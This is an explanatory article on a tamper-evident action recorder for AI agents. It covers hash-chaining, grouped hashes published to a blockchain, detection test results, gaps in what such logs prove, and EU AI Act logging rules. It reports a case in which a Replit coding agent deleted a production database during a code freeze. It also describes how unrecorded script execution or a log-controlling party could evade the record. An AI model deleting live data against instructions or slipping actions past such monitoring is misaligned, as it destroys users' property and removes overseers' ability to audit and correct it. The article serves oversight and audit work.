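Recording a click's intended and executed positions separately is useful because an investigator needs both to check the scaling. But most fields in the click column contain much less information about the refund than those for the API call, since they can only describe what passed through the recorder.

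The name "intent" is also misleading, because it refers to the action the model proposed, not to what the user wanted. The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Unless the operator also keeps the user's message, a reviewer can't tell from even a complete flight record that the refund was wrong.

### How hash-chaining exposes changes

A hash function H turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different string, and in practice nobody can construct other data with the same one. The recorder puts the hash of each event into the next event:

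prevᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁)

Suppose event 6 is the agent typing "840" and event 7 is the final click. If someone changes event 6 to "480", its hash no longer matches the one stored in event 7, and anyone who checks the chain will notice.

A hash chain isn't enough against someone who controls the whole log. They could change event 6, then recalculate the hash in event 7 and every hash after it, producing a false history with no broken links. Preventing this requires storing a later hash somewhere they can't reach.

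The recorder therefore divides the log into groups, typically of 100 events. It hashes the events in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one value, M, is left for the group. An auditor can confirm that a single event belongs to a group of 100 with just seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 events. The recorder then combines M for group t with the value from the group before:

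Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁)

where ∥ means joining the two strings. It publishes Rₜ on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. The operator can no longer replace an old group without contradicting the published value, and the public learns nothing about the refund, because only hashes leave the company.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten sufficient for internal audits, so a blockchain isn't always necessary. Publishing the hash value makes most sense when two companies, such as a shop and the firm that runs its agent, are in a dispute and haven't agreed in advance on a third party they both trust.

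### What the tests measured

The researchers altered a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten different places and recorded how often the recorder detected the change.

| Alteration | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and groups | With publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapped order | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second, consistent version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

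The chain alone missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. In a log that ends when the task does, that event could easily be the refund. These detection rates follow almost directly from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the prototype works as intended.

The full recorder adds little overhead. It took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took much longer, up to 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was preparing a value for publication. Publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the fees the paper assumes.

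Structured fields also made the log easier to search. When the researchers looked for the safety check that had evaluated an action, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the policy field returned only the correct one. However, the researchers wrote both the log and the questions, and a simple text search is easy to outperform. Nobody has tested whether investigators of real incidents work faster or reach better conclusions with the recorder.

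### What integrity can't prove

An unaltered log may still be incomplete, because the recorder stores only the actions that pass through it. If the agent runs a script through `exec_py`, for instance, the clicks inside the script would go straight to the screen without being recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues also state that an action suppressed before it reached the log would leave no sign within its group.

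Someone who has taken control of the computer can also write false entries, and the recorder will protect them just as it protects true ones. They can change entries that haven't been published yet, too. At one event per second and 100 events per group, that is up to 100 seconds of entries, enough to cover the whole refund.

If the operator loses the stored screenshot, its hash proves that a particular file once existed but not what was in it. The operator also encrypts the contents and can hand over keys for chosen events, which would let an auditor read the refund without seeing other customers' details. But the auditor depends on the operator's cooperation and may not think to request the event that explains the mistake.

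Finally, the recorder can't add meaning. A perfectly preserved `left_click(812, 604)` is as hard for a stranger to interpret as it was before.

### A deleted database

Bindschaedler and colleagues illustrate the need for such records with a case from July 2025. Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, had deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Investigators of such a case have to establish which tool call ran, which safeguard checked it and whether a person approved it.

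A readable command would answer only the first question. If the freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, no program was enforcing it. A record that always included a policy field would show this, because the field would be empty for the deletion. Without that field, an investigator couldn't tell whether a safeguard had failed or had never existed, and these problems need different repairs.

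### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has logging rules for "high-risk" AI systems, but they don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that only issues shop refunds probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but one that assessed people's credit could.

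The main logging rule is Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation.

Article 12 doesn't prescribe the form of an action record. It doesn't mention screenshots, coordinates, interface objects or call arguments, or require hash-chaining. It lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, which must log the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, a log of clicks and a log of named calls could both qualify, but bare coordinates would be hard to defend because a reader would struggle to identify a risky event from them.

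Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the company that provides the system to keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs that the organisation controls. If an agent clicks through another firm's website, the deployer has to keep the agent's trace but not the website's records.

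Copilot Studio keeps its detailed logs for only seven days by default, but investigations can start much later. An OpenAI agent accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June 2026, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. Those dates alone don't show when OpenAI noticed or which records survive. After 84 days, though, a log kept for six months would still exist, while one kept for seven days would have been deleted.

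Article 26 also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions but can organise the oversight themselves. The article doesn't specify what an overseer must see before approving an action, so it doesn't rule out a prompt that reads only "Submit".

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls won't be enough to comply when people and AI systems work together. Many failures come from confusion about who had delegated what, or from how people exercised their oversight, and ordinary event logs don't record either. This is one interpretation of the law, and no court or regulator has to adopt it. But it fits the refund, where the missing facts were the user's instruction and the approval.

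Technical standards may eventually give companies more detailed guidance. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft. Its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was still a draft open for comment.
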